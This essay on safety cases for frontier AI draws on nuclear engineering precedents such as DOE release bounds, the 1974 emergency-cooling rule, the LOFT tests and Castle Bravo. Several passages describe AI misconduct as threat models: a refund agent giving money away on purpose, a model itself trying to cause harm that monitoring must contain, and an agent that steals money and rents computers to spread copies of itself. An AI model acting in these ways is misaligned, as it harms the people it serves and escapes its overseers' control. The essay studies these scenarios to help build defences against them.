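# Safety cases for AI systems: from conservative bounding assumptions to evidence-based claims

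## Safety cases and the assumptions they start from

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and industries such as aviation, defence and healthcare followed later. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system may go ahead. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

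Most AI authors borrow their definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), also called Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". A safety case therefore covers one use in one setting and must be reconsidered if either changes.

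The claim is the statement the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and without it a reader can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient. An assumption is something the author takes as true without evidence, or before the evidence is available. The acceptance criterion is the level of harm or risk that the system must stay under. Contractors working to the standard must record every assumption behind a risk estimate, so that a reviewer can reconstruct it, and must agree the criteria with the ministry official responsible for the system's safety. For any risk above the lowest band, besides meeting the criteria, they must show that reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

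Early in a project, a safety case relies more on assumptions than on evidence because the trials have not happened yet. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for its project teams, warns that the strength of a safety claim then depends on how realistic its assumptions are. An author who does not know something can wait for the trial, or assume the worst and check whether the case still holds.

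### A refund agent

A hypothetical company lets an AI support agent decide refund requests. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, and the payment system caps each refund at $50. The company wants to know how much it could lose in a day to wrong approvals.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the agent approves every request and every approval is wrong. The daily loss would then be 2,000 × $50, or $100,000. If the company can tolerate a daily loss of $150,000, the safety case is complete without testing the agent or investigating why it makes mistakes. The figure is the same whether the agent is incompetent, customers have tricked it, or it is giving money away on purpose.

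Suppose the company can tolerate only $10,000. The worst case is ten times that, so the company has to claim that the agent wrongly approves at most 10% of the 2,000 requests, or 200 a day. Replacing the assumption that every approval is wrong with this evidence-based claim is a relaxation. Auditors might support the claim by deciding a random sample of past requests again and comparing their decisions with the agent's. Their result also has to hold next month, when customers may have found new ways to fool the agent and the supplier may have changed the model. The calculation is still pessimistic in one way, because it counts each wrong refund at the full $50.

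Without the cap, the company can't calculate a worst case, because a single request could be for any amount. The 10% figure no longer helps either, because one wrong approval in 2,000, an error rate of 0.05%, could still cost more than $10,000. The company would need to restore the cap or have evidence about the size of the errors as well as their number.

The two closed cases also use different kinds of reasoning. The Ministry of Defence tells its teams to prefer deductive arguments, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, over inductive ones, which extrapolate beyond it, and to put expert judgement last. The $100,000 figure is deductive and the 10% figure is inductive. But the deduction fails if the $50 limit is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent could ignore. It also fails if 2,000 requests is the usual daily traffic and not a limit. If a fraud ring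 sent 10,000 requests in a day, the loss could reach $500,000. The worst-case argument therefore still needs evidence, but mainly about the payment system, which an engineer can inspect, rather than the model, which is hard to understand.

### Bounds, conservative assumptions, margins and precautions

"Every approval is wrong" is a bounding assumption because the agent's actual approvals cannot be worse than that. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, applies the same idea to whole analyses. In its glossary of risk terms, the NRC defines a bounding analysis as one that must meet or exceed the most severe credible outcome in both frequency and magnitude. Somebody has to judge which outcomes are credible, and the bound does not cover outcomes that nobody thought of.

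A conservative assumption is pessimistic but lacks that guarantee. Suppose a pilot found that 3% of requests ended in a wrong approval, and the author assumed 6% to be careful. The estimated loss would be $6,000, which is under $10,000, but a new scam could still push the true rate to 15%. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear operators, treats the worst case as one choice of conservative value and cautions that it may be more pessimistic than the uncertainty warrants. The forum also distinguishes conservatism that addresses uncertainty from conservatism for convenience, where the analyst could find the true value but uses a high one to save effort.

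A margin is the difference between the loss that can be tolerated and the loss that is estimated or assumed. With a worst case of $100,000 and a tolerance of $150,000, the margin is $50,000. With the 6% estimate, which gives a loss of $6,000, and a tolerance of $10,000, it is $4,000. The margin needed depends on how wrong the loss figure could be, so $4,000 may provide little reassurance if the estimate is a guess, while a true upper bound needs hardly any margin.

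A precaution is an action, such as having staff check every refund above $30 before the company knows whether the agent makes mistakes. This may well be sensible, but it doesn't support any claim about the daily loss until someone works out how much of the loss it prevents.

AI companies often combine a conservative assumption with a precaution, and their announcements can sound like upper bounds on risk. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. Eight months later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet its threshold for Critical cyber capability, the level above High. The December assumption was cautious for its time, but it did not set an upper bound on the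 risk from later models. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra because the model may have the critical capability. Such security becomes part of a safety case once somebody argues how much harm could still occur despite it.

### How the method reached AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, wrote the first detailed proposal for frontier models. They were answering a practical gap: researchers and legislators had begun to demand evidence of safety without spelling out what it should look like. For them a safety case shows that the probability of catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below some threshold, and they give 0.1% as an example. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and then argues that neither the parts nor their interactions will cause them. The authors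 sort the available arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be able to cause it, but monitoring and restrictions prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause it and will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the model is safe.

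Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the later arguments in this list as models become more capable, but they acknowledge that those arguments need research nobody has done yet.

Later the same year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a safety case should contain objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which it holds. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise. The claim must also be about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that a developer followed good practice or stayed under the limits in its own safety policy, unless the case explains why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

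Their sample case, which is purely illustrative, sets the acceptance criterion at a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If a deployment lasts a year, that is ten thousand times stricter than the 0.1% in the earlier proposal, for catastrophes of roughly comparable size. The sample also includes a conservative allowance for progress. The case's author assumes a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as some further training, and must write a new case once actual progress exceeds this allowance.

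The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It adopted the defence standard's definition and judged that capability tests were enough to rule out the gravest risks, such as irreversible loss of control, from the models of that time. For more advanced models, it did not think anyone could yet write a full case. It therefore set out to publish sketches, which cover one safety method in detail and include a guess at the evidence needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is one result. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team uses the format to break a broad safety claim into smaller research problems.

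In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue for using safety cases to carry out the commitments that companies had published in their safety policies. In the institute's accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far an evaluation generalises. The gap between 0.1% and one in ten million is one symptom of the first problem.

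### What an AI case can assume the worst about

The refund bound covered every cause of error because the cap applied after the error, whatever had caused it. Without such a cap, an author has to address separately what the model can do, what its users will do, and what the model is disposed to do.

| Subject | Worst-case assumption | What the evidence must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can carry out the harmful task | Safeguards stop the harm, or neither the users nor the model will bring it about |
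| Users | Some users want the harm and follow the best strategy open to them | The model lacks the ability, or it refuses reliably, or safeguards hold against those users |
| Disposition | The model itself is trying to cause the harm | The model lacks the ability, or restrictions and monitoring contain it |

An author cannot rely only on worst-case assumptions in all three rows, because a model that can do the harmful thing and is trying to, with users who want it done, is unsafe unless something outside the model intervenes. Each type of argument therefore keeps some worst-case assumptions and needs evidence on a particular point. In an inability argument, the author can assume that both the users and the model are hostile, and relies on tests of capability. In a control argument, the evidence is about the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the author concedes the capability and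 offers evidence about the model's disposition. Worst-case assumptions help least here, because the author is claiming to know how the model is disposed to behave.

Developers may end up testing a milder case than these assumptions describe. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues assume that some users and models pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. That assumption sets a bound, but testing a system against it requires a red team, a group of people hired to attack the system, to find those strategies and try them. If real attackers would find a better strategy, the test has not covered the worst case. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team is unlikely to think of everything, and fall back on arguing that it is competitive with the attackers it stands in for, which is a claim about people that also needs evidence.

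### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI authors use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when a system is first conceived, use it to shape the design, and continue it until the system is disposed of. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model. The developer tests it and, finding nothing unacceptable, concludes that it is safe to release. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of particular decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests such as firing birds at propellers are one step among many, and nobody would accept an aircraft as safe just because it had not crashed in testing.

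The defence documents support this account of established practice. The Ministry of Defence wants the safety case to start at the concept stage and influence the design. It also wants to find out early if a design is not safe enough, before much time and money has gone into it.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that an AI developer might change training so that a model never acquires knowledge useful for weapons, or that managers might ask, before building a new architecture, whether it would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Without such steps, they warn, the safety case may become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They see the same worry in the views of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes him as expecting "bad epistemic effects" on researchers who set out to argue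 that a model is safe.

The timing of a worst-case assumption also affects what it can achieve. The refund company could choose a $50 cap before it connected the agent to the payment system. A developer who first makes such an assumption just before release can only add safeguards or hold the model back.

Existing papers on AI safety cases partly address this criticism. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, including use inside the company, but noted that their framework could extend to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example and said that safety cases might also inform a decision to begin training. The institute has described a case that evolves throughout development. Feakins and colleagues are aware of these passages but find them thin. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate case for pretraining, which they say separates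 decisions that affect one another, and for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture suit only weaker systems.

A better answer, though these papers do not develop it, is that an AI developer can learn less from a design than an aircraft engineer can. The engineer can calculate the load on a blade before anyone makes it, whereas the developer chooses data and a training method, then has to test the model to find out what it can do. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model. The Ministry of Defence also generally considers evidence about the product more credible than appeals to the development process. This explains why AI safety cases rely on evaluations, but it does not justify leaving the case until the end, since a developer can also test partly trained models and smaller ones.

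There was an example of this by August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Whether training could proceed depended on the evidence, much as the York authors ask. But the hold followed a security incident and early signs of Astra's cyber capability, whereas a through-life safety case would have included the condition from the start of the project.

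## How nuclear engineers bound a hazard and later relax the bound

Nuclear engineers made worst-case assumptions, and later relaxed some of them, decades before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. Official documents record two American examples in enough detail to follow the reasoning. One is a formula for how much radioactive material could escape from a building. The other is a rule on the emergency cooling of reactors, which regulators wrote in 1974 with deliberately pessimistic inputs and relaxed in 1988.

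### A spill of radioactive powder

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for laboratories and plants where workers handle radioactive powders. To estimate how much powder could escape in a form people can inhale, its analysts multiply five factors:

release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

The material at risk is the amount of material the accident could reach. DOE defines the damage ratio as the fraction of that amount the accident affects. The airborne release fraction is the fraction of the affected material that becomes suspended in the air, and the respirable fraction is the fraction of the suspended material that is fine enough to breathe in. The leak path factor is the fraction that gets past walls, ducts and filters. Analysts look up bounding values for the airborne release and respirable fractions in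 DOE's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994), a handbook based on experimental data.

Suppose a room holds 1,000 g of powder in ten cans, and an accident knocks all ten to the floor. The fractions in this table are illustrative, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| What the analyst assumes | Factor changed | Release | Evidence needed |
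|---|---|---|---|
| All the powder escapes as breathable dust | All four fractions are 1 | 1,000 g | A reliable limit on what the room holds |
| The powder behaves as it did in spill experiments | Airborne 0.002, respirable 0.3 | 0.6 g | Experiments on similar powder in similar accidents |
| The exhaust filter works | Leak path 0.001 | 0.0006 g | Tests of the installed filter, and reasons to think it survives the accident |
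| Eight of the ten cans stay shut | Damage ratio 0.2 | 0.00012 g | Drop tests on the cans |

An analyst would call 0.6 g a bounding estimate, though it is more than 1,600 times smaller than 1,000 g. The 1,000 g bound holds for any accident, because an accident can't release more powder than the room contains. The 0.6 g bound depends on the accident being like the ones in the experiments, so the analyst would need different fractions for a finer powder, or for an explosion instead of a fall.

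The filter then reduces the release by another factor of 1,000, but DOE restricts when analysts may count this reduction. Under DOE's *Dose Comparison Calculations*, part of the 1994 edition of its standard for safety analyses, analysts first calculate an unmitigated release. This accounts for the quantity, form and location of the material and the energy available to disperse it, but ignores ventilation, fire suppression and other safety features. The result shows how much depends on the equipment. Analysts then calculate a mitigated release, assuming that the equipment designated as safety-class works, fully or in part. If that equipment can't do its job without a major upgrade, the operator may limit the material at risk instead. In the example, a limit of 100 g would cut every figure in the table by a factor of ten without requiring any more evidence about filters.

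Besides a laboratory test of the filter, the analyst needs evidence that air doesn't leak around the frame, that the contaminated air goes through the filter and not out of an open door, and that the accident itself doesn't damage the filter. The last point is easy to overlook when multiplying the factors. A fire might put more powder into the air and also clog the filter with soot, so the analyst has to choose a leak path factor for conditions during the fire rather than normal operation.

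Analysts sometimes calculate the leak path factor with a computer program, which then needs supporting evidence too. According to *NSRD-10*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, DOE's 2004 guidance on using one such program, MELCOR, contained no experimental validation data, and its continued use would require further verification and validation.

Analysts can also count one piece of evidence twice, because the definitions of material at risk and damage ratio overlap. *Dose Estimation*, from the same standard, tells analysts to use one consistent definition throughout an analysis. If only 200 g of the 1,000 g of powder is in cans that break, they can enter 1,000 g with a damage ratio of 0.2, or 200 g with a damage ratio of 1. If they enter 200 g with a damage ratio of 0.2, they get 40 g of affected powder, a fifth of the correct amount. After more than 20 years of experience with the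 1994 edition, DOE replaced it with *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014). Among the changes, DOE (2026) lists clearer guidance on bounding parameters and on the difference between unmitigated and mitigated evaluations.

### The 1974 rule on emergency cooling

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay. An emergency system has to get water back into the core before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats.

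The acceptance criteria date from January 1974. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), currently limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction of metal with water or steam may not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen it could in theory produce. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must last as long as the fuel needs it.

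Nobody was going to break the main pipe of a commercial reactor to find out whether it met these criteria, so operators had to calculate the result. The original rule gave them one way to do so, which NRC staff later described as a list of about 40 required and acceptable features. The list is still in force as eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models*, and several of its features are plainly pessimistic:

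- The reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments.
- The decay of fission products gives off 1.2 times the heat in a draft standard of 1971, which the analyst reads as if the reactor had been running forever.
- The most damaging single failure has already disabled part of the emergency system.
- In a pressurised-water reactor with a break in an inlet pipe, all the emergency water injected during an early period runs straight out of the break.
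- Once a fuel rod has lost good contact with the water in the first phase of the accident, it can't regain it during that phase, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.

These assumptions multiply. If the standard puts decay heat at 3% of full power at some moment, the analyst uses 3% × 1.2 × 1.02, or about 3.7%. That is 22% more heat than the standard gives, before counting the pessimistic assumptions about the water.

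The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) lets operators reduce the 2% allowance for power if they can show that the lower figure still covers the error in their instruments. A plant whose meters are accurate to 0.6%, for example, could assume 1.006 times its licensed power instead of 1.02. This small relaxation depends on a narrow claim, which an engineer can check by calibrating a meter.

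### When a pessimistic input is optimistic

Which assumption is cautious may depend on the question being asked. If the question is whether the containment building will burst, the pessimistic assumption is a high pressure inside it, so an analyst might suppose that the sprays that reduce the pressure have failed. For core cooling, the pessimistic assumption is a low pressure, because thinner steam leaves the core less easily and holds back the rising water. Appendix K therefore requires analysts to assume that all the pressure-reducing systems are working. Using the high pressure from the building calculation would make the core look safer than it is.

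Analysts can't always tell in advance which assumption is conservative, so in some places Appendix K, written in 1974, requires them to search for the worst value. They treat the main pumps as either jammed or spinning freely while water refills the core, whichever gives the hottest cladding. For the flow out of the break, they try at least three values of a discharge coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and continue below 0.6 if the peak temperature seems to lie there, because the fastest leak doesn't always produce the hottest cladding.

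The method in Appendix K was regarded as conservative, but it contained an optimistic part. Its acceptable formulas originally included the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, which estimates how quickly heat passes from a dried-out rod to the surrounding steam and water. Later research found that the formula overestimates heat transfer in some conditions, which makes the calculated cladding temperature too low. The NRC let operators who already used the formula continue because it judged the rest of the calculation pessimistic enough to cover the error.

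A worst-case calculation for one accident can add to the risk of another. In its final rule (Federal Register, 1988), the NRC noted that lower calculated temperatures would let fuel designers arrange the core so that fewer neutrons hit the wall of the reactor vessel. This makes the vessel less likely to crack when cold water reaches it under pressure. Pessimistic assumptions about pipe breaks had been restricting this option. They could also mislead operators, who need to know what the reactor is likely to do when they prepare for a small leak. The NRC acknowledged that the old methods might lead to worse operating procedures.

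### What the experiments found

Between 1974 and 1988 the NRC, the industry and several foreign institutions tested the pessimistic assumptions. The best-known facility was LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a small but real reactor in Idaho. It produced 50 MW of heat, compared with more than 3,000 MW for a large commercial reactor. Engineers scaled its parts so that a broken pipe would lead to the same events in the same order as in a full-size plant.

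On 12 May 1979, engineers simulated a complete break of a main inlet pipe in a test called L2-3, with the fuel running about as hard as in a commercial reactor at normal power. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) gives the preliminary results. The cladding temperature peaked at 914 K (about 1,185 °F) five seconds after the break. WREM, a set of programs built to follow Appendix K, had predicted a peak about 575 K higher, or around 2,220 °F. The official method therefore put this core slightly over the limit, while the actual cladding was about 1,000 °F below it. Five calculations with other programs came within about 120 K of the measurement, and one of them was about 5 K too low.

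The cladding stayed so cool partly because water rewetted the rods within seconds, while the reactor was still losing coolant. Appendix K forbids analysts to count on this. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes how researchers then checked whether the effect was real. The thermometers on the outside of the rods might have acted as cooling fins, or might have been measuring a very local effect. Tests in other facilities showed that the rewetting was real, but that the thermometers did lower the first temperature peak somewhat, so the measured 914 K is a little lower than it would have been without them.

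The rewetting also depended on the main pumps. It would not occur if they lost power at the moment of the break and were disconnected from the heavy flywheels that keep them turning. An operator who wanted to rely on the rewetting would therefore have to show that the pumps would keep turning. In a later test, L2-5, the engineers set up the pumps to prevent rewetting, and the cladding reached about 1,078 K (1,480 °F). This result is more useful for a safety case because the cladding stayed some 700 °F below the limit without rewetting.

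The tests also contradicted Appendix K's assumption that, for a time, all of the emergency water escapes through the break. Only a small part of it did. But LOFT was small, and water and steam might behave differently in a wide vessel. An international programme called 2D/3D was running full-scale tests, but had completed only one on this question when the NRC changed its rule. That test showed more margin than the small-scale tests had.

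Modro and colleagues found that recent computer programs calculated the flow of water in LOFT fairly well but still got the early rewetting wrong, and therefore the cladding temperature. The NRC was about to allow realistic calculations even though the available programs could not yet reproduce this rewetting, one of the experiments' main discoveries. The programs' errors were mostly on the safe side, but an operator who claimed a calculation was realistic would have to say how large the errors were.

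### Realistic models with an allowance for error

The 1988 revision let operators either continue with Appendix K or use a model that realistically describes the accident. If they chose the realistic model, they had to compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the criteria. Engineers call this second approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

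NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the accompanying guide, put the high probability at 95%. It also called for a realistic model to predict the average of the experimental results, with the error covered in a separate estimate of uncertainty. Modellers had previously built pessimism into each step, so nobody could tell how much the final result contained. The guide still let them use a conservative bound for a quantity too difficult to estimate, provided that the overall calculation stayed realistic.

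The 95% applies only after the pipe has broken. Because a large break is extremely unlikely, the overall chance that a reactor will overheat this way is far below one in twenty. A 5% chance of overheating after a break would be too high if breaks happened every day. The NRC considered large breaks so unlikely that the choice of method would make little difference to public risk.

The NRC developed its own procedure for estimating the uncertainty, called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU). Engineers begin by specifying the accident and the plant. They list the physical processes involved, rank them by how strongly they affect the peak temperature, and check that the program adequately models the most important ones. Meanwhile, they freeze the program so that nobody can adjust it to fit the answers. They compare its predictions with experiments of several sizes to see how large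 the errors are and whether they grow with scale. Finally, they vary the important inputs across their plausible ranges and combine the effects into one spread of temperatures.

Scale gets so much attention because nearly all the experiments are much smaller than a power reactor, and a program might match every one of them and still be wrong about the plant. Under the NRC's guide, a program that can't handle the change of scale is unacceptable if its errors make the plant look safer than it is. Most test rigs also used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, so engineers had to estimate the uncertainty about the fuel separately.

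### Why 59 runs are enough

Each simulation takes a single value for every uncertain input, such as the decay heat or the size of the gap inside a fuel rod. To find the spread of outcomes, engineers can draw every input at random from its range, run the simulation, record the peak temperature and repeat. They usually need 59 runs to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of possible outcomes stay below. That number follows from a result the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s.

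Any one run has a 95% chance of coming out below the 95th percentile, because that is what the percentile means. The chance that all 59 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

In the other 95.2% of cases, the hottest run reaches or exceeds the 95th percentile. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes are no hotter than their hottest run. This is a 95/95 statement. With 58 runs, the confidence would be only 94.9%.

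If the hottest of the 59 runs is 1,950 °F, the plant passes with 250 °F to spare. The engineers don't have to assume that the temperatures follow a bell curve, and they need 59 runs whether 5 inputs are uncertain or 50. The method tends to be a little pessimistic, since the hottest of 59 runs falls on average at about the 98th percentile. If one statement has to cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together, the usual extension of the formula requires 124 runs.

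The arithmetic doesn't test whether the program is right. If the program leaves out a physical process, more runs won't correct the omission. The input ranges come from experiments and judgement, and if they are too narrow, the 95/95 statement will understate the uncertainty about the real reactor. The engineers must also use the result of their first set of runs. If they do two sets of 59 runs and report the one with the lower maximum, the chance that their figure is below the 95th percentile rises from under 5% to more than 9%.

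### What made the relaxation legitimate

One commenter on the 1988 change told the NRC that it was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that the large safety factors had served the public well in 1974, when engineers knew little about how the cooling would perform, and that it was reasonable to reduce them as the uncertainty shrank. It estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5% would save between $18 million and $127 million over time. This financial motive doesn't make the experiments wrong, but it does mean that operators will mainly look for evidence that supports smaller safety factors.

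The strongest point in the NRC's favour is that it kept the acceptance criterion at 2,200 °F through the revision, so anyone could see that only the estimate had changed. If an AI company raised its capability threshold at the same time as it reported a milder test result, readers would have no fixed standard against which to compare the old and new results.

The new models also had to match experiments, including ones near the conditions of the accident. The NRC's advisory committee and a second group of reviewers generally favoured the new uncertainty method, but both recognised that nobody had yet demonstrated it completely, and some members doubted that anyone could. The NRC went ahead because the rule didn't approve any particular model. Each model would still need its own review, which the NRC expected to take about a year of one person's work.

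Operators could continue to use Appendix K, as 17 of the 21 commenters on that question had recommended. No plant had to rely on the new method before its owner was ready, and reviewers could compare it with a familiar calculation. Offering both methods was safe only because the old one was known to be more pessimistic overall. Otherwise, operators could have done both calculations and submitted whichever gave the lower temperature.

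The NRC also addressed errors that the old pessimistic assumptions had masked. Once changes to the model had lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more, an operator could no longer use the faulty heat-transfer formula in conditions where it was optimistic. Operators had to report significant errors within 30 days and could not offset one error against another. A mistake that raised the temperature by 40 °F and one that lowered it by 30 °F counted as 70 °F, not 10 °F, because two large mistakes are a reason to doubt the model even when their net effect is small.

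How relaxing a bound affects safety depends on how people use the margin it reveals. If the calculated peak falls by 300 °F and the operator changes nothing, the plant is as safe as before and its owner knows more about it. But the revision was meant to let some plants run at higher power. The NRC acknowledged that a reactor with 5% more power would have less margin below 2,200 °F, and that owners might install smaller or fewer emergency cooling components. It judged that the power increase would add negligible risk and that the net effect on safety would vary by plant.

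A criterion can stay fixed and still be the wrong one. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators adopted the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for keeping the core in a shape that water could cool. Researchers have since discovered further ways in which cladding becomes brittle, and in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) the NRC proposed new criteria to deal with them. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop both limits. The industry now wants to leave fuel in reactors for longer. In an accident, such fuel may break into fragments and spill out of its cladding, which a temperature limit doesn't directly address. In July 2026 the limits in the regulation were still 2,200 °F and 17%.

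## What physical limits contribute to a bound, and what AI lacks

An analyst who studies a powder spill knows that a room holding 1,000 g can't release more than 1,000 g. The author of an AI safety case often has no such figure to start from. There is an argument that worst-case assumptions are therefore of little use for AI:

1. A worst-case assumption settles a safety case only if the worst case is finite and someone can state it.
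2. For physical hazards, the amount of material, the energy stored in it and the conservation laws put a ceiling on the worst case.
3. Harm from an AI system depends on what it can do, what it has access to, how many copies are running and how other people respond. No known law caps the combined effect at a useful level.
4. A true bound on the harm is therefore too large to be useful, and any smaller bound rests on claims that people can reasonably dispute.

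The conclusion is correct for the gravest harms from AI but not for some smaller ones. Physical bounds also depend more on theory and judgement than the argument implies.

### A finite worst case can still be useless

The worst case for AI is finite if the author counts only people alive today, because a system could kill at most all of them, or about 8 billion. No acceptance criterion would permit that many deaths. As with the refund agent, a finite worst case also has to be below the criterion.

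A safety case can also succeed without a ceiling if it shows that the harm is improbable enough. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues takes this approach and sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This approach requires evidence about probability, which a worst-case assumption can't supply.

The lack of an upper limit on harm still matters. If the event would kill 1,000 people, an annual probability of one in ten million means 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If it would kill 8 billion, the same probability means 800. Both systems meet the criterion, although the second has eight million times as many expected deaths.

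### When the fuel is outside the system

Physical limits are strongest when everything that could cause the harm is inside the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the example of the unfounded fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. By design, the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than conceding that there is enough material and calculating that a meltdown is unlikely to bring it together in a dangerous arrangement.

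Such a ceiling limits only the material or energy, so analysts still have to work out the harm. A kilogram of radioactive powder endangers more people beside a city than in a desert. But the powder thins out as it spreads and can't multiply.

An inventory of hazardous material doesn't bound the harm when the hazard can draw fuel from its surroundings. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would cause more fusion further out. The atmosphere would then be the fuel, so they couldn't have bounded the worst case by counting the material in the bomb.

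Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller addressed the question in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the losses always exceed the gains, whatever the starting temperature.

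Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision caused a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded the energy the reaction released, though only by a small factor near the highest temperatures they considered. They thought the reaction should be measured. Reaching those temperatures would take bombs far larger than any under consideration. In a large enough volume of hot air, another process would also drain energy from the electrons.

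The physicists left open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also pointed out that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Their calculation ruled out one route to disaster but did not limit the harm from a very large bomb.

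In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. Even then, the bomb would have to yield 20 million megatons, more than a million times the largest American test. The gap is so wide that an error of a factor of two or ten in one input would not matter.

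For the most serious harms, AI is more like the atmosphere problem than the powder spill, because a system could draw on other people's computers, money and laboratories. Suppose an AI agent steals money and rents computers to run more copies of itself. Like a fire, it keeps spreading only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. If each copy starts 0.8 new copies on average before someone shuts it down, 100 original copies lead to an expected total of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 500. At 0.95, the total is 2,000. At 1 or above, the formula gives no upper limit, and the spread continues until the agent runs out of computers or money, or people find a better way to stop it.

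An author could in principle bound the harm by showing that the figure stays below 1. But the figure depends on how quickly companies notice stolen money and close accounts, and on how well the agent hides. Banks and cloud providers may respond faster or slower next year, whereas radiation losses follow from the physics of electrons and will stay the same.

### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

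In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by a US defence agency, reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

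*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of fears about particle colliders, takes its explanation of the error from the researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which the designers counted on as fuel. The rest was lithium-7, whose reactions they had left out of their model. The lithium-7 also reacted when neutrons struck it, which made the explosion larger.

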